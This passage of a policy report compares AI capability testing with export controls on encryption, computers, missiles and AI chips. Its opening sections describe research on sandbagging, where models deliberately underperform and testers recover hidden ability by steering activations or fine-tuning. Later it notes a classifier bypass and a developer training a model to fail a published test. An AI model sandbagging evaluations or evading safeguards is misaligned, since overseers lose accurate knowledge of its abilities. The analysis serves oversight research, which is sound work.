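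Testers with access to a model's internal activity now have another method. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it sandbagged. At a given layer the activity is a long list of numbers, h. The average difference between the two conditions gives a direction, v, scaled to length one. The method changes the activity to

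h − (h·v)v + t\*v

where h·v is the activity's current position along that direction and t\* is its position when the model is honest. In other words, it moves the activity to the honest position and leaves everything else as it was.

In one small model, the internal activity was at −28 when the model was sandbagging and +68 when it was honest. As the researchers moved the activity towards the honest position, accuracy stayed low and then jumped at around +31, about 61 per cent of the way there. Moving it only to zero recovered 26 per cent of the hidden performance. Because a push that falls short of the jump has little effect, this result helps explain why *The Elicitation Game* found that adding a push in roughly the right direction did not work.

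Across eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, matching fine-tuning. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge that a model was withholding. The method could therefore help testers who suspect a dangerous ability but have no demonstrations of it.

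However, the method needs a few examples of the same model answering honestly, which Le and colleagues could get by supplying the password. A tester examining an unfamiliar model that sandbags would need another way to get them. The direction also depended on how the model had learned to sandbag, so one found in a model prompted to sandbag did not work on a model fine-tuned to do so. The method failed completely against circuit breaking, and it is of little use to outside testers who lack the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), which studies similar edits, notes that anyone with the access they require could already use supervised fine-tuning, and warns that someone could use the same knowledge to train models that resist such edits.

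All this evidence comes from models that researchers made to sandbag. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two early studies with the same limitation. In one, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. In the other, they gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that nobody would deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. Such studies show that models can sandbag when told to or given an obvious reason, but not how often they would do so otherwise.

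When Redwood wrote about sandbagging, it could reasonably argue that models were barely able to think of it as a strategy. That argument is now weaker, since both Jang and colleagues and Anthropic have seen recent models reason about holding back. Redwood also suggests checking whether a model does unexpectedly badly compared with earlier models, or fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. These checks are easy to run, but they can't help much with an ability if nobody knows what level of performance is normal.

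A few demonstrations are easy to produce, so testers have good reason to fine-tune on the tested tasks even if they see no sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now.

Fine-tuning may become less dependable as models improve. Redwood notes that models sometimes do best with methods people would not use. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could have made them worse. A model might also recognise that it did not write the demonstrations, and do well when continuing someone else's text but underperform again when writing its own. One proposed remedy is to insert human corrections at irregular points in the model's own answers, so it can't predict which parts a person will write.

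### What developers have committed to

Several developers' safety policies address later enhancements, but only in general terms. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It also makes sandbagging a "Research Category", which the *Preparedness Framework* defines as an area of possible severe harm that does not yet meet the criteria for regular tracking. Treating a test result as a lower bound is the right starting point, but reviewers still need to estimate how far a model's capabilities could exceed it.

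In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was preparing a new version, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a more specific test. For models that needed full testing, the company would assess whether they were unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic therefore had to account for predictable improvements, but not for surprising ones or for methods that only a few people have. The test depends heavily on what counts as surprising. Cheap enhancements have repeatedly produced large gains over several years, so another large gain should arguably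 not count.

Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, makes risk reports central and includes rules on outside reviewers' access to them. Outside review could be a useful check on a safety margin if the reviewers can see the assumptions behind it.

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned "early warning" tests that would raise an alarm some way below the danger level. This would leave a margin for progress before the next round of testing.

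*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The median was 17 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes danger thresholds and the margins below them. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion in that area would have scored only 39 per cent, the lowest such maximum among the four areas compared.

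Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A safety margin is hard to check when the threshold it is measured from is undefined. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite.

Written commitments now have some legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be easy to identify if a developer promised a 10-point margin and left only 5. But most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and commitments worded that way are very hard to violate.

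## Export control of functions that are shipped switched off

Makers of network equipment sometimes sell a product with its encryption built in but switched off, and later supply a key to customers who want it. Export officials must decide whether to classify the product with the encryption off or on. American officials classify it with the encryption off, provided it is locked securely enough, and control the key separately. A developer that offers a powerful model behind safeguards hopes the model will be assessed in much the same way, with the safeguards in place.

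### How an export list works

An export list describes goods by their technical properties. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the American list, the Commerce Control List. According to BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, it has ten categories, each divided into equipment, testing and production equipment, materials, software and technology. An exporter finds the entry that matches the product. The entry gives a classification number and the reasons for control, such as national security. A chart of countries then shows whether those reasons require a licence for the destination. An exporter can also need a licence because of who the customer is or what they plan to do with the product.

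Encryption equipment falls under entry 5A002. According to BIS's *Encryption Outline*, the main part of that entry, 5A002.a, covers products that use encryption to keep data confidential, with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits or the equivalent. Modern encryption typically uses 128- or 256-bit keys, far above this limit. Corresponding software falls under 5D002, and many mass-market products qualify for a less restrictive entry.

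Many of these descriptions come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 governments coordinate export controls on arms and civilian goods with military uses. Each government applies the agreed list through its own law. Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* explains that encryption is on the list because people could use it to undermine national and international security.

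### Cryptographic activation

BIS has a special rule for encryption that a customer can't use until the manufacturer enables it. "Cryptographic activation" means enabling a product's encryption through a manufacturer-provided mechanism that works only for a single item or for one customer's items. For example, the manufacturer might issue a licence key that works with only one serial number. BIS's *Cryptographic Activation* explains how this affects the product's classification.

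| What the exporter sends | Does the main entry, 5A002.a, cover it? |
|---|---|
| Encryption that works without activation | Yes |
| Encryption behind a secure lock, not yet activated | No |
| The same product after activation | Yes |
| Encryption behind a lock that is not secure | Yes, even before activation |
| The key or other means of activation | No, but 5A002.b or 5D002.b does |

Tying each key to one item or customer limits the damage if a key leaks. If a maker protected all its routers with the same password, anyone who learned it could unlock them all. Such a password would not meet the definition of activation, so the main entry would cover the routers from the start.

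The lock must also be secure, because controlling the key is pointless if customers can turn on the encryption without it. If a hidden menu setting turns on the encryption, the product has the same classification as one whose encryption is already active. But BIS's guidance includes no technical test of security, such as a budget B (as defined earlier for attainable capability) that the lock must withstand.

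The rule applies the control to the activation key instead of the product. Most encryption exporters rely on a standing permission, described in BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, which replaces individual licences if they meet its conditions. To use it for activation keys, an exporter must first send BIS a classification request with technical details of the encryption. It can then supply keys immediately to customers in listed partner countries. For most other countries, it must wait 30 days and can then proceed if BIS has not objected. Officials can therefore learn what the encryption does before anyone outside the partner countries switches it on.

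American policy used to be stricter. In its *Encryption Policy Q&A* of October 2000, the government told exporters that the encryption controls covered both products with "dormant cryptography" and the means of enabling it. That was a platform review, since a product's classification depended on what it could do once enabled. By 2011 the American rules included the newer term, cryptographic activation. It appears in BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011), in a note that stops exporters from classifying encrypted telecommunications equipment as if it had no encryption.

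*License Exception ENC 740.17(b)(3)*, a summary for exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), includes the requirement for a secure lock in an older definition of activation, whereas the current guidance applies it when classifying the product. After changes to the Wassenaar list in 2016, the exemption for inactive encryption moved from a note into the main entry, but BIS said this did not alter its scope. The present rule assesses the product's configuration and separately controls unlocking it.

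### Licence keys and renewals

Many products need a new key every year to keep working. BIS clarified the status of these keys in section 734.19(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which deals mostly with advanced chips and the equipment for making them, added this section. The section took effect on 2 December 2024, and the rule was published in the Federal Register on 5 December. BIS was particularly concerned about keys for chip-design software.

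The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a key that lets someone use a product, or renews their right to use it, the same classification as the product. A key for hardware goes in the matching software entry, so the key to equipment in 5A992 falls under 5D992. If the exporter needs a licence for the product, it needs one for the key too. A licence for the product normally covers the key until the licence expires, but it does not cover upgrades.

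An export licence requirement can also arise after the sale, for example if the government puts the customer on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain goods. Any further keys then need a licence, even if the customer has used the product for years. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advised companies to watch for this when renewing licences, and noted that many types of software now need an export licence for Russia or Belarus.

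Section 734.19(b) does not apply to keys that "unlock dormant functionality in an item", so the first activation of built-in encryption falls under the activation rule. BIS explained that a new feature can move a product from an uncontrolled class to a controlled one, and that its policies on this vary between categories of goods. It invited comments on how the two kinds of key should relate, but the text had not changed by August 2026. Because the activation rule applies only to encryption, an exporter can't assume that BIS will ignore every securely locked function.

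Encrypting software is a stronger lock than switching off a function, because a recipient without the key has only scrambled data, while the owner of a locked router already has everything except permission to use it. Under the same regulations, sending unclassified software abroad does not count as an export if the software stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a set standard, and the sender does not intend to store it in certain countries. Anyone who knowingly hands over the decryption key needs the same permission as for handing over the software.

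### Open cryptographic interfaces

Some products ship with an open cryptographic interface, which lets a customer or another party insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. The trade called such a product "crypto-with-a-hole". An interface doesn't count as open if the product accepts only encryption code that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, or if the interface offers a fixed set of encryption methods that nobody can change.

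In some respects, BIS treats an open interface more strictly than strong encryption behind a secure lock, even though the open product may contain no strong encryption. Only the maker of the locked product knows what the customer will get, and only that maker can refuse to supply the key. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by BIS under its earlier name, the Bureau of Export Administration, let companies send products with open interfaces to a list of partner countries. They needed a licence for other destinations, unless the customer was a subsidiary of an American company. The current standing permission for these products still covers only customers located or headquartered in listed countries.

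General programming interfaces don't count as open if they accept any kind of software and contain no encryption themselves. Without this exclusion, the rule could cover almost any computer that runs other people's programs. But the exclusion also limits the rule's use as a template for AI. A language model's programming interface is similarly general, yet some of the largest gains described earlier came from scaffolding that customers could attach through such an interface.

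### A router sold, activated and renewed

Suppose an American company sells a router to a private telephone company in a country that is not on the partner list. The router can encrypt a gigabit of traffic per second with 256-bit keys, but only after the maker supplies an activation key tied to the router's serial number.

In March 2025 the maker ships the router with its encryption locked. The lock is secure, so 5A002.a does not cover the router. The maker still has to check whether another entry covers it and whether the customer or destination is restricted.

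In August the customer orders the encryption. A router that can encrypt at least 250 megabits per second with keys longer than 80 bits counts as "network infrastructure", a more sensitive class, and so does the means of activating that encryption. The maker sends BIS the technical details, waits 30 days, hears no objection, and emails the key in September. It must also include the sale in its half-yearly report. If the customer had been a foreign defence ministry, the maker would probably have needed an individual licence. The router now falls under 5A002.a, so the encryption rules apply if the customer resells it abroad.

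The customer also pays each year for the right to use the router's software, including the encryption. In June 2026 the government adds the customer to the Entity List and requires an export licence for sending it any item covered by American export rules. When the software licence runs out that September, the maker can't send a renewal key without government permission, even though the router is the same as it was a year earlier.

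The router then stops encrypting if its software is designed to require a valid yearly key. If the maker had sold a permanent activation, the government would have no renewal to block. Section 734.19 gives officials a second chance to intervene only when the customer still needs something from the maker.

### Three conditions for trusting a lock

The regulations do not list general principles, but relying on a lock in this way makes sense only under three conditions. Officials must know what the locked function does, the people who have the product must be unable to bypass the lock, and the maker must control the key. The router meets all three conditions because BIS knows the speed and key length before activation, the customer can't bypass the lock, and only the maker can issue a key.

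Locks on ordinary equipment have often been less reliable. Rigol, a Chinese maker of test instruments, sold keys that unlocked extra functions on its oscilloscopes, each tied to one instrument's serial number. In the 2010s hobbyists learned to generate valid keys, and many owners of a cheap model used them to get the performance of a more expensive one. Each key still worked on only one instrument, as the encryption rule would require, but Rigol no longer controlled who could make keys.

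In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limiter relied on checks between the chip, its built-in software and the driver, the program that lets a computer use the card. Within weeks Nvidia published a test driver that accidentally removed the limit on some computers. It withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. In 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that bypassed the limiter on most cards that had one.

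In 2023 researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and an independent colleague showed that they could break into a Tesla's entertainment computer and turn on features that owners normally pay for, such as heated rear seats. The weakness was in the processor, and they said Tesla could not fix it with a software update. But their method required skilled work on each car, whereas a single key generator could work for every owner of the same oscilloscope model.

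None of these companies was trying to satisfy an export rule, and they may have spent less on their locks than a maker of sensitive equipment would. The cases are therefore better evidence of how locks fail than of how often. They also show that a lock has to stay secure for as long as customers have the product, which for hardware can be many years.

### A hosted model

A hosted model only partly meets the condition that officials know what the locked function is. Anthropic knew a good deal about the abilities it was locking in Fable 5 because it had tested Mythos 5 without safeguards. But a test score describes a model less fully than a key length describes encryption. Better scaffolding can raise a model's score, while a router's 256-bit encryption stays the same whatever other software the customer runs. Reviewers could classify a hosted model by its measured abilities, but they would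 have to revise the classification as methods improved, and they would miss any ability that nobody had thought to test.

How secure a lock is depends on its type. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations, much as an equipment maker ties an activation key to one customer. To use the model, anyone else would have to steal the weights or get into an approved account. Equipment makers face similar security problems.

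A router can check a signed key exactly, but Fable 5's classifiers have to infer what a request is for, and a user can disguise the request. Britain's AI Security Institute found a partial bypass within hours. A router lock that let a skilled customer use some of the encryption after so little work would probably not count as secure. The June 2026 directive, which restricted both models, in effect treated Fable 5 as already unlocked. But unlike an unlocked router, Fable 5 still blocked most attempts at misuse, so treating it as unlocked overstates what an ordinary user could do.

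The developer of a hosted service can control the key more tightly than the router's maker can, because customers need the developer's servers for every request. If a customer is added to a restricted list, the developer can close the account at once instead of waiting for a yearly renewal. It can also improve the lock for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable's new classifier. But a prompt that gets past the classifiers may work for anyone who reads it until the developer notices and blocks it, much as Rigol's customers could all use the same key generator.

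An approved tier therefore comes fairly close to meeting the conditions on the lock and the key. The case for reviewing only the configuration on offer is much weaker for a public tier that relies on classifiers.

### An open-weight model

An open-weight model does not meet the secure-lock condition if its only protection is refusal training or a filter supplied with the weights, because a user can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning and run the weights without the filter. Under the logic of the activation rule, a reviewer should treat such a model as already unlocked, much as other export rules classify equipment by its maximum performance.

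A model with released weights also fails the condition that the key be controlled. Users can fine-tune it without a key from the developer, and they never need to renew one. If the government later restricts a user, the developer has no key to withhold. The developer can replace a weak lock only in versions it has not yet released. The locked function is also harder to predict than a hosted model's, because the weights stay available as methods improve.

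Leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training gives better protection, but the user can still add what the maker left out, as with a product that has an open cryptographic interface. This comparison somewhat understates the protection, because standard encryption methods are public and a competent programmer can easily add them to a product, while fine-tuning did not easily restore the missing biology knowledge to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A reviewer would need to estimate how hard the missing material is to get before deciding how strictly to treat the model.

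The encryption rules also contain an exemption that would be risky to copy. Under section 734.17, publicly available encryption source code and programs compiled from it can fall outside the export regulations if the publisher meets certain conditions. A similar exemption for AI could free an open-weight model from control because its developer had published it, even though anyone could unlock it. A review would then have to come before publication to affect who gets the model.

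## Export control by the most a product could do

The rule on cryptographic activation classifies a router by what it does when it leaves the factory, provided the lock is secure. Other export rules classify a product by the most it could do, even if the version on sale does much less. This approach suits products whose owners can raise the performance without a key from the maker, for example by adding processors to a computer or putting a lighter warhead on a missile.

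### Computers and the boards that go into them

The United States has long required licences to export powerful computers, because they help in designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and developing advanced conventional weapons. Until 2006 officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They then adopted a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. APP counts only high-precision arithmetic. It also gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which officials considered much more valuable for national security. The formula adds up the processors:

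APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

R is the highest number of calculations a processor could theoretically do per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted calculations per second. A computer whose non-vector processors could together do 4 trillion calculations per second therefore rates 1.2 WT, regardless of how fast its owner's programs actually run.

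The 2008 version of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American control list, covered computers above 0.75 WT. It also covered "electronic assemblies", such as processor boards, if the maker had designed them so that several together could exceed that limit. So a single board could need a licence even if it was far below the limit. But the list exempted boards specially designed for a family of products whose maximum configuration stayed within the limit.

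Suppose two companies each make a board rated at 0.2 WT. One company's board fits only its own cabinets, which hold at most three boards, so the most a customer can build is 0.6 WT and the board is exempt. The other company's cabinets hold up to eight boards, so a customer can reach 1.6 WT and the list covers the board even when a customer buys only one. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's current list keeps both the rule and the exemption, but its limit is 70 WT, about 93 times the American limit of 2008.

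Officials rated a complete computer only by the processors inside it when it shipped. A customer could therefore buy a small computer without a licence and add to it later. In 1998 the Defense Department warned that a foreign buyer could expand a computer this way through upgrades each too small to report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security partly closed this gap by telling exporters in guidance that officials would judge an application on the final configuration of the customer's system. In its example, a customer with a 0.70 WT computer wants to add 0.50 WT. The exporter must write 1.2 WT on the application and describe the old computer, including its type and number of processors. Both the old computer and the upgrade are below the 2008 limit of 0.75 WT, but the combined system is 60 per cent above it. This works only if the exporter knows what the customer already owns, which is hard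 to find out if the customer bought the first computer second-hand or from another supplier.

The guidance also gave some weight to access. Exporters had to identify anyone who would use the computer remotely, and officials could require a separate security plan for each site whose users had access to the computer's full power. If the remote users belonged to a large company and could run only certain business programs, one plan was enough.

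### Computers that users could expand themselves

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a Stanford University study of whether export controls on computers still worked. In the study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for a limit high enough for government and industry to enforce but low enough to cover the computers needed for important military work.

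They found that a new kind of server was making enforcement harder. To expand most of these servers, the owner switched the machine off, inserted more processor boards and restarted it. One model, the Cray CS6400, accepted new boards while running. Manufacturers had relied on their service engineers to notice what customers were doing, but customers could upgrade these servers without an engineer. The main obstacle to getting a powerful computer was therefore money rather than skill, as a fully expanded server could cost more than a million dollars, while a small version below the limit cost a few hundred thousand or less.

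Goodman and colleagues also considered how easily a computer could be moved, how many were in use, and whether the maker sold through dealers. They estimated that in mid-1995 nobody could effectively control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected this floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research applications required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations required at least about 10,000. They recommended setting the limit near either the floor or the military requirements, depending on how cautious the government wanted to be, and reviewing it at least once a year.

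Easy expansion was therefore one reason for a higher limit. If a customer can turn a small server into a large one without help, officials who rate the small server at its maximum know what the customer could have, but they can prevent the expansion only by controlling a great many small servers.

In January 1996 the government relaxed its rules to let companies sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian customers in countries such as Russia and China, but it kept a limit of 2,000 for military customers there. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, found that approved licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, though the new policy may not explain the whole drop. Companies also illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before selling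 any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and gave officials ten days to object.

In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott, joined by Patrick Homer, published a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". According to GAO, they also discussed a proposal to review each computer at its highest attainable level of performance instead of as shipped. This would have been a platform review of complete computers, and they noted that it would remove the concern about upgrades unknown to both the exporter and the government.

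GAO recommended that the government evaluate both this proposal and the option of physically modifying computers so that customers in countries of concern could not expand them past the limit. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented, although it recorded that the agencies had examined neither option.

The proposal would have greatly overrated many computers. Most servers of this type had between 4 and 16 processors, but Silicon Graphics' Challenge series could hold 36. Officials would have rated a four-processor Challenge as if it were nine times as powerful, although many customers would never have expanded it. The proposal was meant to prevent countries of concern from secretly upgrading American computers past the limit, but the agencies GAO asked had no evidence that any had done so. This is weak reassurance, because inspectors usually checked only that a computer was still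 where it should be, and China had not allowed those checks.

### What "uncontrollable" meant

The limit for civilian customers in countries such as Russia and China kept rising.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This is a 27-fold increase in six years. After the last change, a columnist in eWeek (2002) expressed some astonishment at being allowed to sell a supercomputer to Pakistan but not to take a penknife on a domestic flight.

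The government justified the increases by saying that computers below each new limit were "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable". In *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, Johnson (2000) objected that neither term was defined in law or regulation. Officials said they had relied on the Stanford studies, but Johnson found that those studies discussed the terms only generally, without measurable criteria. GAO had already criticised the 1995 study for vague thresholds, such as its suggestion that computers became difficult to track somewhere between 200 units and several thousand.

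The lack of a definition mattered because GAO and the Commerce Department disagreed about what to measure. GAO looked for foreign companies that could supply similar computers. Its companion report on foreign supply, *Export Controls* (1998), found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. Commerce called this test an outdated Cold War concept because markets had become global and porous. Both could be right about the facts, since American companies could dominate the market while their computers and parts still reached restricted customers through dealers. Without an agreed definition, nobody could say which fact should determine the limit.

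In practice the market determined the limit, since Johnson reported that officials based the 1999 threshold for military customers on how fast they expected computers with four and eight Intel processors to be by July 2000. The president's report to Congress accepted that computers in the newly freed range had important military uses, including aircraft design and submarine detection. Goodman and colleagues had at least acknowledged that controllability is a matter of degree and depends on how much people will pay for enforcement. Whether an AI model's ability is "easily attainable" similarly depends on the budget, the B in the attainable-capability formula, so the label is incomplete if a reviewer doesn't give one.

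### Missiles and machine tools

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries, rates missiles and drones by their greatest possible range. Its strictest category includes complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting them. The European Union used the regime's annex of 14 March 2024 for its latest export list, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

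The regime defines range as the maximum distance the system can travel in stable flight, fully fuelled and on the most favourable path. External constraints such as operational restrictions and the reach of a radio link don't count, and a drone's range is measured one way. A surveillance drone that normally flies 160 kilometres out and then returns therefore has a range of at least 320 kilometres, even if its operator loses contact at 150 kilometres.

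Governments must also consider how far a missile could go with a lighter load. A rocket's final speed is v = u ln(m₀/m₁), where u is its exhaust speed, m₀ its mass at launch and m₁ its mass once the fuel is gone. If we ignore air resistance, gravity during the burn and the Earth's curvature, its maximum range is v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

A hypothetical rocket has 2,000 kilograms of fuel, a 1,200-kilogram structure and an exhaust speed of 2,250 metres per second. With an 800-kilogram payload, its mass falls from 4,000 to 2,000 kilograms and it travels about 248 kilometres. With a 500-kilogram payload, its mass falls from 3,700 to 1,700 kilograms and it travels about 312 kilometres. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as a 250-kilometre rocket, but its range with the lighter payload puts it in the strictest category. The owner can lighten the load without a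 key, spare part or help from the manufacturer, so a promise to use only the heavier payload would give little protection.

International lists treat machine tools, which cut metal and other hard materials, in a similar way. The main entry covers machines that can be equipped with computer control according to the maker's specification, so leaving out the controller does not remove a machine from the list. The nuclear suppliers' list rates some machines by their accuracy "with all compensations available", meaning after every correction the maker could feasibly apply to that model. A maker therefore can't avoid the control by selling an accurate machine without its error correction.

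### AI chips built to fit the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under the main test, a chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of this exchange, called the interconnect speed, matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

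The rule applied to chips that had this interconnect speed or were "programmable to have" it, so a maker could not avoid the rule by slowing the connection in software. Nvidia designed versions of its chips with a permanently slower interconnect. The A800 had the same processing score as the restricted A100, but its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to go faster. The H800 was a similar version of the more powerful H100. Chinese companies could buy the A800 for about a year.

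In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the test. The new version dropped interconnect speed and relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The TPP formula doubles MacTOPS, because each step is two operations, and then multiplies by the numbers' length in bits. The rule uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which is assumed to be the highest figure the maker advertises. The A100 can do 156 trillion of these steps per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. The following figures are based on Nvidia's published specifications.

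| Chip | Interconnect, GB/s | TPP | Restricted by the 2022 test? | Restricted by the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | No | No |

The 2023 rule also made it harder to split a powerful chip into smaller ones for the customer to combine. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 still needs a licence if its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. A chip half the size of an A100, with half its TPP, would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density, so the rule would still cover it. A quarter of an A100 would have a TPP of 1,248 and escape this test. The density test serves the same purpose as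 the old rule on processor boards, but officials can apply it without knowing what system the customer will build.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP was just below 2,400, where another part of the rule would have applied, and its density was also low enough to stay outside the rule. The H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance but could read its memory faster, which is a considerable advantage when running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

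By January 2026, officials were using memory bandwidth as well as processing performance to set export controls. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule allowed case-by-case review, subject to conditions, of licence applications to export chips to China if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 policy had been to presume refusal. The new TPP limit was more than four times the level at which the 2023 restriction began, and Nvidia's H200 qualified for case-by-case review.

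Rating a product by its maximum does not stop a supplier from lowering that maximum just enough to pass, as Nvidia did with the A800. This was easier because the rule covered only chips with both high processing power and fast interconnect, so Nvidia could give up some interconnect speed and keep all the processing power. But a limit can still work if what it measures closely tracks the danger, because a product redesigned to pass is then safer. The H20 was much less useful than the H100 for training large models, so the 2023 limit had achieved part of its purpose.

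A developer could do something similar with an AI model. If reviewers required it to score below 50 per cent on a published hacking test, the developer could train it to do badly on that kind of puzzle while keeping most of its other hacking ability. Varied, unpublished tests would make this harder, but then the developer could not know in advance whether its model would pass. Chip makers, by contrast, can calculate a chip's TPP before building it, which helps them plan honestly but also helps them design around the rule.

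### The cost of rating by the maximum

A rule based on the most a product could do affects many customers who will never use its full capability. The 2023 chip limit covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300 that Nvidia sold to video game players. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. BIS created a licence exception that let exporters of some chips notify the government instead of applying for a licence.

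The missile regime had a similar problem with drones, because many that carry cameras can fly more than 300 kilometres. In 2020 the United States decided to treat some drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour more leniently, although the other members had not agreed to change the rules.

Complicated limits also burden companies whose products fall outside them. One commenter on the 2022 chip controls told BIS that the new rules affected tens of millions of separate items, each needing analysis or other handling. Another warned that companies unsure of the rules would refuse lawful sales. BIS disagreed that only a few experts could understand the controls, but it simplified the calculations.

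The rule also fails when customers can easily combine ordinary products. The exemption for processor boards depends on a cabinet having a fixed number of slots, but by 1995 people could link office workstations into a cluster with standard network equipment and free software from the internet. Goodman and colleagues judged most clusters uncontrollable because none of their parts was controllable. They did not base their proposed limit on clusters, since slow connections made clusters poor at tasks such as weather prediction, in which the processors constantly exchange results. But clusters were already good at work that could be divided into independent pieces. Johnson reported in 2000 that an organisation could build a very powerful system entirely from parts that needed no licence.

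A cluster has no obvious maximum configuration, because its owner can always add another computer. Rating each workstation by the largest cluster it could join would have put nearly every office computer under control, so the government kept raising its limits instead. An AI model is more like a workstation than a cabinet with eight slots, because there is no obvious limit to what can be added to it. A reviewer therefore has to set a budget for trying to unlock its capabilities.

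Any fixed limit also goes out of date. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) warned that trying to control inherently uncontrollable products harms exporters, undermines the credibility of export controls and wastes government resources. Its computer panel suggested "sunset" provisions, under which controls on some types of equipment would end automatically. Goodman and colleagues wanted yearly reviews instead, because they had seen the government put off reviews until industry pressure became intense. A sunset clause removes outdated controls without anyone having to act, but it also removes useful ones if officials do not renew them in time.

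## Defence procurement of equipment fitted for a weapon but delivered without it

Armed forces often buy a ship or aircraft with room for equipment they have not bought yet. In Britain this is usually called "fitted for but not with". The builder leaves space for the missing item and allows for its weight, and may also install the power supply, wiring or software it will need. The buyer orders the item later, and a dockyard or aircraft company installs it, usually during a refit. Some export rules rate a product by its maximum capability because officials fear that the customer will upgrade it, but in this case the customer is a defence ministry that wants the upgrade.

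Leaving equipment out makes the first purchase cheaper. It also lets a navy postpone its choice of weapon, which is useful because a warship may serve for 30 years and missiles change faster. A government that expects plenty of warning before a war may decide to buy the missing equipment only when it needs it. But the warning has to be long enough for a factory to make the equipment, a dockyard to install it and a crew to learn to use it. Delivery may also take longer in a crisis because other countries may be ordering the same missile.

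### A helicopter and two classes of warship

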